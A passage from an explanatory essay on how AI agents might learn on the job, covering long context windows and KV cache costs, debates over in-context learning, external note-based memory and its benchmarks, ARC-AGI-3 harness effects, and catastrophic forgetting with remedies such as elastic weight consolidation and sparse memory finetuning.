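The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts every day of the year, and 250 working days would need only 25 million tokens. But an AI agent may process much more text than a person does in the same job, because it reasons in tokens and reads the full output of every tool. The estimate also assumes that text captures what a worker needs to learn, which is reasonable for a programmer but not for the biologist in Patel's example, who learns from looking at slides.

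Epoch AI also found that context lengths had been growing by a factor of 30 each year. At that rate, it would take about a year to get from 1 million tokens to 35 million, and less than three years to reach 10 billion. If they grew by a factor of three each year instead, reaching 35 million would take a little over three years and reaching 10 billion more than eight. It seems unwise to rely on the faster rate, because longer windows cost more to run. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier model, with a 10-million-token window, but decided not to release it because of the cost.

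### What the memory costs

Much of this cost comes from the KV cache, whose size is easy to calculate:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is needed because the cache stores both a key and a value. An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and can pick out different things. The head size is the length of each key or value. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. The table applies this to Epoch AI's two rates.

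| Tokens | Screen recording | Text and thought | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days | 0.33 TB |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days | 3.3 TB |
| 35 million | 19 hours | About a year | 11.5 TB |
| 10 billion | About 8 months | About 270 years | 3,300 TB |

For comparison, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 processors linked to work as one, has about 14 TB of fast memory. One worker's year of text and thought would fill most of that memory, and the rack could otherwise serve many users. Running an AI employee this way in 2026 would be physically possible but usually too expensive. Keeping several months of screen recordings in context is far from feasible without some way to compress them.

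A longer window requires more computation as well as more memory. In full attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a window 35 times as long requires 35 times as many comparisons per token. Processing the whole record from the beginning takes about 35², or 1,225, times as many comparisons in total. Reusing the record can be expensive even if the developer stores the cache. Suppose a company charged $1 per million tokens to read a context for the first time and a tenth of that to reuse it. Reading the year's record once would cost $35, which is trivial compared with a salary. But an agent that took 1,000 steps a day, reusing the whole record at each step, would cost $3,500 a day.

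Several changes to the design of attention reduce the memory. The example, with its 8 key-value heads, already uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. If the model had 64 heads and each kept its own, the year would need 92 TB. Storing each number in one byte would halve the 11.5 TB but lose some precision. A sliding window caps the memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, but an attention layer that uses one loses direct access to everything older.

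Other designs replace the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. Without softmax, an attention layer can add up the products of each value and its key in a single matrix, and apply that matrix to each query. The matrix takes the same memory after a billion tokens as after a thousand, but details get lost because everything has to fit into that space. NVIDIA, in a blog post about its own method of compressing context into weights, compares the alternatives at up to 128,000 tokens. Full attention keeps predicting well as the context grows, but becomes slow. Recurrent designs with a fixed-size state, such as Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, stay fast but predict less well.

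Newer designs are more selective about what they write to the matrix. One approach, the delta rule, first checks what the matrix *S* already returns for a key *k*, and then corrects it towards the new value *v*:

S ← S + β (v − Sk) kᵀ

This is a gradient descent step of size β on the squared error between *Sk* and *v*, so Hammond's comparison with fast weights applies almost literally. polymath707's essay *Pathway to continual learning* notes that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, uses attention of this general type, which suggests that it can work in a very capable system. The essay also proposes keeping the matrix between sessions.

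A developer can also combine the two kinds of layer. If three-quarters of the layers in the example used a fixed-size state, the remaining cache for a year of text would take about 2.9 TB, or 1.4 TB at one byte per number. Memory requirements alone therefore don't rule out learning a text-based job in context. These savings usually make exact recall worse, though, and it isn't clear how much exact recall a job requires. For example, a person who read a textbook a year ago may still have the skill it taught despite having forgotten nearly all of the wording.

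### How well models use what is in the window

A model with a million-token context window doesn't necessarily use all of it well. The easiest tests require the model to find a sentence hidden in a long document. Passing shows that the model can access the information, but is little evidence that it can combine hundreds of small observations into better judgement. NVIDIA's comparison more broadly measures how well a model predicts text as its context grows, and full attention does well on it. But 128,000 tokens is little more than one day of reading and thinking at Epoch AI's rate.

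Vending-Bench is closer to a job. An AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business, where each task is simple but the aim is to make a profit over a long period. Around the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI reported that models sometimes "derailed" and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. It also said that chatbots can give too much weight to their own earlier mistakes in a long conversation, and that users often find it easier to start a new chat.

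These agents failed while their context windows still had room. They had access to what had happened and still acted badly, so a larger window would not have helped them. The complaint about old mistakes suggests that more experience can even make a model worse. But these observations come from 2025, and models have become much better at long tasks since then. The failures show that a large window wasn't sufficient for those models, but not that the problem is permanent.

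Epoch AI was optimistic, and thought that frontier models were getting much better at using long contexts. It proposes more reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for staying consistent until the end. But if a task takes a month, each attempt takes a month too, unless the developer can speed up the simulation. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, says that researchers can run some experiments in parallel but often need the results of one before they can plan the next. He calls this perhaps the strongest reason to think that AI progress will take a long time.

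Long research projects also give little feedback. A researcher may spend months on a direction before learning whether it was good, so an AI system in training would need many long attempts to find a few successes. Developers might avoid this by training on tasks that last a few days and hoping that the skill extends to longer ones, but Patel's doubt about contexts longer than those in training applies to this approach.

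Another objection is that the record leaves out tacit knowledge. Epoch AI accepts that a written summary of past work loses a lot, but suggests that a system could spend idle time connecting and condensing what it has seen to make the context more useful. It could also store a trained KV cache in place of ordinary text. Such a cache can hold information that is hard to put into words, which answers part of the objection, but it can't recover something that never entered the context, such as a conversation in the corridor.

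### Amodei's case for longer contexts

Dario Amodei has suggested that these problems may be manageable. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it looks. He has also suggested that in-context learning may be enough, and that making the context longer is one way to make it so.

Several facts support this view. A model starts a job with far more general knowledge than a new employee, so it only needs to learn what is specific to the workplace. Even by Epoch AI's estimate, six months of text and thought is about 18 million tokens, and the cache would take about 6 TB before any of the savings above. Building such a window doesn't obviously require a new scientific idea. Developers would need more memory and more training on long tasks, and they are already working on both.

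Hammond adds that the context may not have to last for years. He thinks learning through weight updates may not offer much beyond in-context learning as long as companies release smarter models every few months. At 100,000 tokens a day, three months comes to about 9 million tokens. However, the new model would not automatically have what the old one had learned at a particular firm. It would have to process the record again, because it could not use the old model's cached keys and values, which come from different weights.

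Long contexts also don't offer an easy way to combine the experience of many copies. If a thousand agents each work for a month, nobody can simply merge their caches into one, whereas a training run can use all thousand records. This limit wouldn't stop an agent from matching a person, since people can't merge their memories either.

Amodei's proposal seems plausible for a job whose concepts are familiar and whose local details are written down. He didn't describe his evidence in the 2025 remark, so it adds little weight by itself. He also hopes for more than ordinary office work. He has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and geniuses would presumably have to come up with ideas that aren't in their training data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with him about this more ambitious case.

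### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes thinks much of the discussion confuses knowledge with information. A longer context might stop a system from losing track of a project, but that is different from learning a new way to understand the world. His examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and DeepMind's deep Q network, which learned Atari games by trial and error. Both began with random weights and had no expert play to copy, and each thing they learned helped them learn the next. Byrnes says no system of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

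He then asks whether a model could acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict each next move of a deep Q network as that network learns the game Breakout, improving from random play over a million iterations. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it continue playing. If the transformer had learned how to learn, it should keep improving over the next 10 million moves, until it used strategies it had never seen. Byrnes expects that it wouldn't, even if every move fitted in its context.

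He reasons that the original network improves because a learning rule changes its weights millions of times. The transformer would have to reproduce the cumulative effect of those changes using only activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes its input. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs and find the network's learning rule, but training a transformer searches only the much smaller set of programs that a transformer can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer mere imitation.

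The same reasoning applies to a model that learns from human text. Byrnes thinks it can imitate both someone new to a branch of mathematics and someone who has studied it for a month, because its training data contains text by both kinds of people. He doesn't think it can imitate the process of learning well enough to keep learning for years in a field that doesn't exist yet.

The regression experiments partly support both sides. They show that a transformer can learn a learning procedure, and Byrnes accepts that context can imitate a few weight updates. But each attention layer did roughly one step of gradient descent. If the same held for a model with 80 attention layers, it could do about 80 steps in one pass through the network, and a longer context would not increase that number.

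Byrnes doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, so these models do more than imitate. Byrnes believes his conclusion still applies to them because their weights are fixed after training, but the imitation argument alone doesn't establish that.

### Attempts to teach a fixed model to learn

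Algorithm distillation is a direct attempt to do what Byrnes says is impossible in practice. Laskin and colleagues (2022) took records of reinforcement learning agents getting better at their tasks and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the record so far. When they gave the transformer a new task with its weights frozen, it improved as its own record grew.

Byrnes isn't convinced by the result. The model may have learned how to learn, but it may instead have learned good strategies from the agents it watched and only needed to work out which one to use. He compares the second case to watching a friend take an hour to beat the last enemy in a video game and then beating it in five minutes with the friend's strategy, which doesn't show that anyone has become a better learner.

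A commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample. The paper trained a model on one agent's learning history, scrambled in many ways to create variety, and then tested it on very different tasks. In one graph, the model improves much faster than the agent it learned from. But the model had probably also learned from later parts of the agent's history, not shown in the graph, when the agent played better. The commenter conceded that the graph didn't settle the matter. As a simple test, Byrnes suggested stopping the recording long before the agent reaches its best play and seeing whether the model goes on to surpass the agent.

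Another system, OmniRL, is harder to dismiss. It was trained on many automatically generated tasks, then improved with experience at new ones while its weights stayed fixed. However, it didn't beat a decent conventional learning agent, and it works only on tasks with a limited set of discrete situations and actions. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 steps, but the network kept learning correctly up to step 100.

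These results refute the strongest form of the claim, that a fixed network can never pick up a learning method by imitation. They are less relevant to months of novel work. To play slot machines well, a network only needs to track the number of plays and the average payout for each machine, which it can easily hold in its activations. Research produces new concepts that depend on other new concepts, and neither OmniRL nor the slot machine network had to do anything similar.

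### Whether new concepts can live in the context

Byrnes's second argument concerns this kind of understanding. He predicts that if a language model were trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context, it would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books. Making sense of a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and each layer of the model can build only on the layers before it. Its limited number of layers may run out before it gets from the basic concepts to the advanced ones. A student solves this problem by learning over several weeks. Her brain changes as she studies, so matrices are familiar by the time she reaches eigenvectors.

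However, a model can write down intermediate conclusions and read them back, so it doesn't have to do everything in one pass. This makes the results of the last layers available to the first ones. For example, a model could work out a good explanation of matrices and write it into the context. The cache would then hold a representation of the concept that the model can use when processing later tokens. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing explanations that work well for it, and for noticing when it hasn't understood something.

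Byrnes answers that these notes are just more textbook material, which the model has to make sense of from scratch for every token. If a good explanation were enough, the original textbooks would have provided it. Little information also passes from one forward pass to the next. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the network computes internally. Byrnes's critics acknowledge this limit but think models may manage despite it, since a long chain of reasoning contains many thousands of tokens.

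Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment, so Byrnes's prediction remains untested. One critic agreed that current models would fail it, but expected that further scaling might be enough. Another worried that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have implied that a transformer could never do eight hours of expert programming, which involves learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a model that has seen billions of lines of code hardly needs to learn anything to do this, because it can combine what it already knows. This is a fair answer, but it weakens his case against Amodei's position, because if eight hours of expert work needs so little new understanding, several months of it may not need much more.

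The disagreement therefore matters most for work that creates new concepts along the way. The critic who expected scaling to help also acknowledged that developers might need more deliberate methods of continual learning before AI could automate AI research. But he thought current methods might still be enough, since statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and there is still a lot to discover with them.

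## Written memory outside the model

An agent can save notes in external memory instead of keeping everything it has seen in its context window. The notes take far less space than a year-long context, but they contain only what the agent chose to record, and a later session can't recover the rest.

### From a failed task to a useful note

Suppose a coding agent works on the website of an online shop, and one Monday it has to add a $3 gift-wrapping charge to the checkout. A test expects a gift-wrapped $49.99 cable to cost $52.99, but the agent's code gives $5,002. After an hour of searching, the agent finds that the electronics table stores prices in cents, while every other table stores them in dollars. It converts the price, and the test passes. Written memory can save the next session that hour:

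1. The agent acts and sees the result, here a failed test and later a passing one.
2. It decides what to record. Most of the hour's searching is of no further use, but the fact about cents is.
3. It writes a note: "Electronics prices are in cents, all others in dollars. Convert before adding."
4. A week later, the agent has to write a report on refunds in a new session, and the harness retrieves the note.
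5. The agent applies the note. It recognises that some refunds are for electronics, converts those prices and gets the report right at the first attempt.
6. When the shop later switches every table to dollars, the agent revises or deletes the note. If it doesn't, its next report will show electronics refunds at a hundredth of their real value.

Products divide this work between the model and the harness in different ways. An instruction file, such as Claude Code's Claude.md, suits short facts that matter to nearly every task. A larger store needs retrieval. The agent can search the store by keyword, or the harness can use an embedding model to turn each note and the current task into lists of numbers, then pick the notes whose numbers are closest to the task's. Compaction, in which the model summarises a full context and continues from the summary, also produces a note, usually for finishing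 the same task. The researcher Daniel Paleka thinks two levels are enough. He would put all useful feedback into the instruction file and turn any section that grows long into a skill file, a written procedure that the agent opens when it needs it.

An agent can also save a lesson as a program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra doing this while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game. A program is a good way to store a procedure because the agent can run it without interpreting it again, and a test can reveal when it stops working.

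### Where the cycle breaks

Agents often don't use memory tools unprompted. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents had memory tools that worked, and their instruction files mentioned memory 32 times, but they wrote at most one note in each of five runs. Another agent had four relevant notes in its store and never looked at them in 114 turns. When the harness put notes into the context, agents began to look up notes and replace outdated ones. The experiment was tiny, and every graded run passed its tests, so it doesn't show how much memory helps.

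Developers can take this choice away from the agent. After each completed task, a tool in Adventures in Nodeland's *Your Coding Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes. I Built a Fix* (2026) automatically extracts what went wrong and how the agent fixed it. Keeping the raw logs is even simpler, but Hugging Face's *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own* (2026) calls them only potential memory, because an agent can't use an archive if it can't find the relevant part.

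The agent may also record the wrong lesson. The shop's agent could have written "divide prices by 100", which is right only for electronics. A mistake in a note can do more damage than a mistake in one session, because every later session may repeat it. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which very specific notes from earlier experiments kept an agent using a weaker type of forecasting model. They also warn that misleading or malicious text from one task could influence later ones, though they didn't test this.

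Even a correct note can do harm if an agent uses it on a task where it doesn't apply. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with and without memory and found that memory made agents fail some tasks they could otherwise solve. Most of these failures happened because the agent reused something from memory without checking whether it applied.

Some skills are hard to put into notes, as Patel's saxophone analogy suggests. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), free-form notes raised an agent's success at the first attempt by 4.6 percentage points, to 37.4%. A second memory design raised it by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. On the last 300 items, however, the second design did better, succeeding on 22.0% of them, compared with 16.7% for free-form notes and 15.0% for no memory. Even after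 hundreds of items of practice, the agent still failed most of its first attempts. It isn't clear whether the notes left out what mattered or the model couldn't draw the strokes well even with good advice.

### The case that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, argues that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In the setup it describes, a model that finishes a task writes a few short memories that always stay in its context, such as that a company prefers to communicate in German. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which stays on disk until the model needs it.

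The essay illustrates this with invented numbers. A model has a context window of 1 million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the memories and documentation, compresses them and carries on. The author considers this rate of 10,000 tokens a day close to a worst case, since most memories could point to the documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

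The handover depends on whether the new model can compress the old notes or has a longer window. For example, if it halves the old notes and must then last another 50 days at the same rate, it needs a window of 1.25 million tokens, which seems manageable. Written notes have an advantage over a KV cache because any later model can read them. They are also easier to hand on than fine-tuning, which a company would have to repeat for each new version. And they can stay on the company's computers, so the developer doesn't need to train on private data.

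Written memory is a simple idea, but the author says it has often worked poorly because good memories are hard to write. The model has to identify information a fresh copy of itself would lack, then predict how that copy will react to the note. ChatGPT's early memories were often irrelevant, and in the author's experience Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, still brings up notes where they don't belong.

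Developers could train this ability directly. The essay's author proposes having a model complete a task and write notes, which new copies then use to attempt further tasks. The reward depends on all of their scores, minus a penalty for long notes. The author guesses that about 89% of the later tasks should be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. This is a sensible way to address several of the failures above, but the author hadn't tested it.

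Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported in February 2026 that when he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked for similar work that he and his coding agents had done before. In his example, the agent notices that an unrelated project two months earlier ran into a problem because a dataset needed a non-obvious processing step before a certain tool could use it, and it takes this into account in its new plan. Ball found it hard to see why this wasn't on-the-job learning, and it required no new architecture.

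Ball's report is one user's impression, with no comparison to how the agent would have done otherwise. It does show that old code and project files can serve as memory, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. But the agent reused a fact about a dataset, which is easy to write down. The report is weaker evidence about judgement or taste, which Patel's editors developed over months of work.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges a related limit. It distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and says that gains in intelligence come only with the next model. It suggests that this hardly matters, because if new models arrived every hour and their notes became dense enough, the result would be the same as continual learning. That conclusion seems hasty, because a new model is normally better due to the developer's improvements to its training, not because it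 learned from answering one company's phones. The new model won't have anything the old one learned within a session but couldn't put into notes, however soon it arrives.

One exception is knowledge that people publish. Gwern, commenting on the essay, points out that documentation on the public web can end up in the training data of later models, so people who work in public get better results from each generation without extra work. This may take a year or so, and it doesn't work for lessons that a company keeps confidential.

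### What memory adds in controlled comparisons

Many memory benchmarks don't measure whether memory helps an agent do its job. LongMemEval, for instance, asks 500 questions about histories of roughly 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) argues that tests of this kind give the agent an explicit question to look up, whereas a working agent must realise for itself that something in its memory is relevant. LongMemEval's successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is closer to real work. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know about a specialised web environment, such as its workflows and pitfalls. But the memory system still only has to find evidence that answers a question.

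*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured improvement at work more directly, using series of related problems in six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can't know in advance but can discover from experience. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. As in the online shop, electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, making some of the agent's knowledge out of date.

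Every system went through each series both with its accumulated experience and starting afresh on each problem. The measure of learning is how much of the available room for improvement the experience captured:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40% without experience and 55% with it would have a gain of 25%, since it gained 15 of the 60 points it had been missing. The table gives the average gains for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

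| Model | What it keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full conversation | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Conversation with compaction (Claude Code) | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieved memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full conversation | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Conversation with compaction (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
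| GPT-5.4 | Playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

All twelve combinations in the study had positive average gains, so experience helped without any change to the weights. But they missed most of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. The best result did come from keeping the conversation, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system Mem0 had the same gain, and the margins of error are large. The series are also short, with at most tens of problems, so keeping everything is much easier than it would be in a job that lasts for years.

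Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at carrying lessons over when conditions changed, although it adapted less well to new information. In the database series, models often held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In a series about medical studies, no system learned much, apparently because chance patterns misled them.

*Continual Learning Exam* let agents keep their notes through 120 professional tasks of five levels each. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. The paper mainly compared allowing one submission per level with allowing a second after feedback, rather than comparing agents with and without memory. An agent that failed a level also automatically failed all later levels of that task. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much the notes helped.

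The results for ordinary coding are less encouraging. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used 111 tasks on which a lesson from the project's history had already helped one model in tests. When five other models received the same lessons, four solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more of the tasks and the fifth showed no change, but none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from chance. Four existing memory systems then had to find useful lessons in the same histories themselves. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and memory system, the agent did no better than without memory.

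Chen and colleagues focused on 133 tasks that a coding agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. In fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of them, which shows how much a single attempt depends on luck. With A-Mem, one of the better memory systems, and only relevant past tasks to learn from, it solved 40.4%. Gains on some tasks added 11.4 points and losses on others subtracted 6.3, for a net gain of 5.1 points.

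Putting the complete records of earlier sessions into the context cut the average number of steps from 185 to between 113 and 142, apparently because the records preserve details of how the agent worked that shorter notes leave out. However, the agent had to process 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with about 6 million with A-Mem.

Small studies of memory can easily mislead. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), the harness kept reminding a small coding model of its latest finding. After 48 tasks, the model had solved 29 with reminders and 25 without, but after all 98 it had solved 47 with reminders and 48 without. Just repeating a task changed the outcome about one time in five.

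Qin and colleagues tested five agents on a task closer to research, which was to work through series of related machine-learning problems with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while the other started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the versions with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, their average lead was 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6's final solutions scored 7.6 points higher with memory, while the other four agents finished within a point of the versions without it.

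Much of the early lead came from having a working solution sooner, since an agent scored zero until it submitted one. Once the researchers adjusted for when the first solution arrived and how good it was, no agent still had an advantage. In a separate test on one series, agents received written notes from either related or unrelated problems. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated notes improved the final results about as much as related ones. The agents seem to have learned more about getting started quickly than about finding better solutions. But each series had only three to five problems, which gave the agents very little experience to learn from.

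The gains look small partly because there was often not much to learn. A capable model can read a repository's code for itself, and it already knows the standard methods for forecasting. Asawa and colleagues hid the useful facts and found more consistent gains. Private workplaces probably fall between these two cases. These studies are good evidence that the memory systems available in 2026 were unreliable, but weaker evidence that better notes couldn't be enough.

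### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger effect appeared in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then apply them over several levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry notes through a game and choose what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. Neither harness changes the model's weights. The table gives the scores on the benchmark's semi-private games and the total costs, to the nearest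 $1,000, for each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
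| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is about as large at the same effort level. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

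OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why. In July, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

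This would also explain why extra effort mattered much more in the Standard harness. Astra's score there rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while in the adapter it hardly changed. A model that loses its train of thought after every move has more to gain from thinking hard each time.

The gap is good evidence that preserving more of a model's working state can greatly improve its performance with the same weights. It is also evidence against relying on short notes alone. Astra's notes were unusually precise, with a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves, but it still performed far worse with them than with the adapter. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it could learn a new game efficiently with fixed weights.

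Memory may not explain the whole gap. The adapter changed two things at once, and ARC Prize's scores for Astra don't separate their effects. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions that differ from their training. Some of the 36-point difference at maximum effort could come from this mismatch. The gap also doesn't measure progress between models. TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the lower score came from the Standard harness.

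The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher figure is the vendor's own, and a harness can help in ways other than memory.

These results also concern memory over a short period. The Standard harness carries notes through a single game, and ARC Prize describes the adapter as keeping reasoning between requests, not as carrying lessons from one game to the next. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so what a player learns on one level usually stays true on the next. An employee has to remember a lesson for months, recognise when it is relevant to a different task, and notice when it has stopped being true. Memory helped much less in the coding and research studies, which test these abilities more directly.

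## Changing the weights after release

Developers can also use a model's experience to update its weights. This may suit skills and judgement that are hard to write down in a note, and what the model learns this way takes up no room in its context. The main difficulty is that training a neural network on something new can damage what it already knows.

### Why learning one thing can damage another

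Catastrophic forgetting follows from the way networks learn. Let L_A be the model's loss on an old task A, a number that is higher when the model does worse. The gradient ∇L_A is a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. To learn a new task B, gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L_B, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

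The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning B also improves performance on A, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and learning B raises the loss on A.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, with gradients of (1, −2) for A and (1, 1) for B. The dot product is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1, so a training step on B with η = 0.1 raises the loss on A by about 0.1 while lowering the loss on B by about 0.2. Training on B looks successful, and the procedure doesn't detect the harm to A.

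A model that has fully learned A can also forget it while training on B. The first step on B barely hurts performance on A, because A's gradient is close to zero. But that step moves the weights away from the best point for A. A's gradient then tends to oppose B's, so later steps do more damage.

Training on both tasks together avoids much of the problem. In the example, the combined gradient is (2, −1), and a step against it lowers the loss on A by about 0.4 and the loss on B by about 0.1. This is why one training run can cover thousands of subjects if the developer mixes them, and why replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, works well. But the set of old examples grows with experience, and a modern model goes through several training stages, each of which might need its own examples.

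Elastic weight consolidation, the classic remedy from 2017, doesn't need the old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that A depends on:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the set of weights after training on A, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's outputs on A are to weight *i*. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.005 if Fᵢ is 1. The model therefore learns B mainly by changing weights that matter little to A. But each new task adds more weights to protect, so the model becomes less and less able to learn new ones.

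Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Richard Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. One cause is that some units end up giving the same output for every input, so training can no longer adjust them.

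Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly finds the few units that contribute least and resets them to random values. The new units start with no influence on the output, so the reset does no immediate harm, and the method doesn't reset them again for a while so they have time to become useful. Sutton's team tested this on image recognition and simulated robots, with networks far smaller than a language model. A large language model might absorb many updates before loss of plasticity becomes a problem, but a model meant to learn for years could well reach that point.

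### Changing fewer weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing only the weights most specific to a new fact (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025). In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a trainable list of numbers. The model looks up 128 slots for each token.

When a new fact arrives, the method counts how often the model uses each slot to process it. It then adjusts each count for how often the model uses that slot across 1,000 batches of ordinary text, with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. A slot used in 990 of the batches probably helps with something general, such as grammar, so the method multiplies its count by only 0.01. For a slot used in just two batches, the multiplier is 5.8. The method updates the 500 slots with the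 highest scores and freezes the rest of the model.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a different set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full finetuning, which can change every weight, and by 71% after LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It fell by 11% after sparse memory finetuning, for the same amount of learning. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) explains part of the gap, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

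This is a large improvement, but the task doesn't require changing the weights because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can look up facts. They hope the method will eventually help agents get better at coding and reasoning, but they haven't tested this. Their model also had the memory layer from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to models that are already trained, and also reports minimal forgetting, again on factual questions.

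### Learning from the model's own attempts

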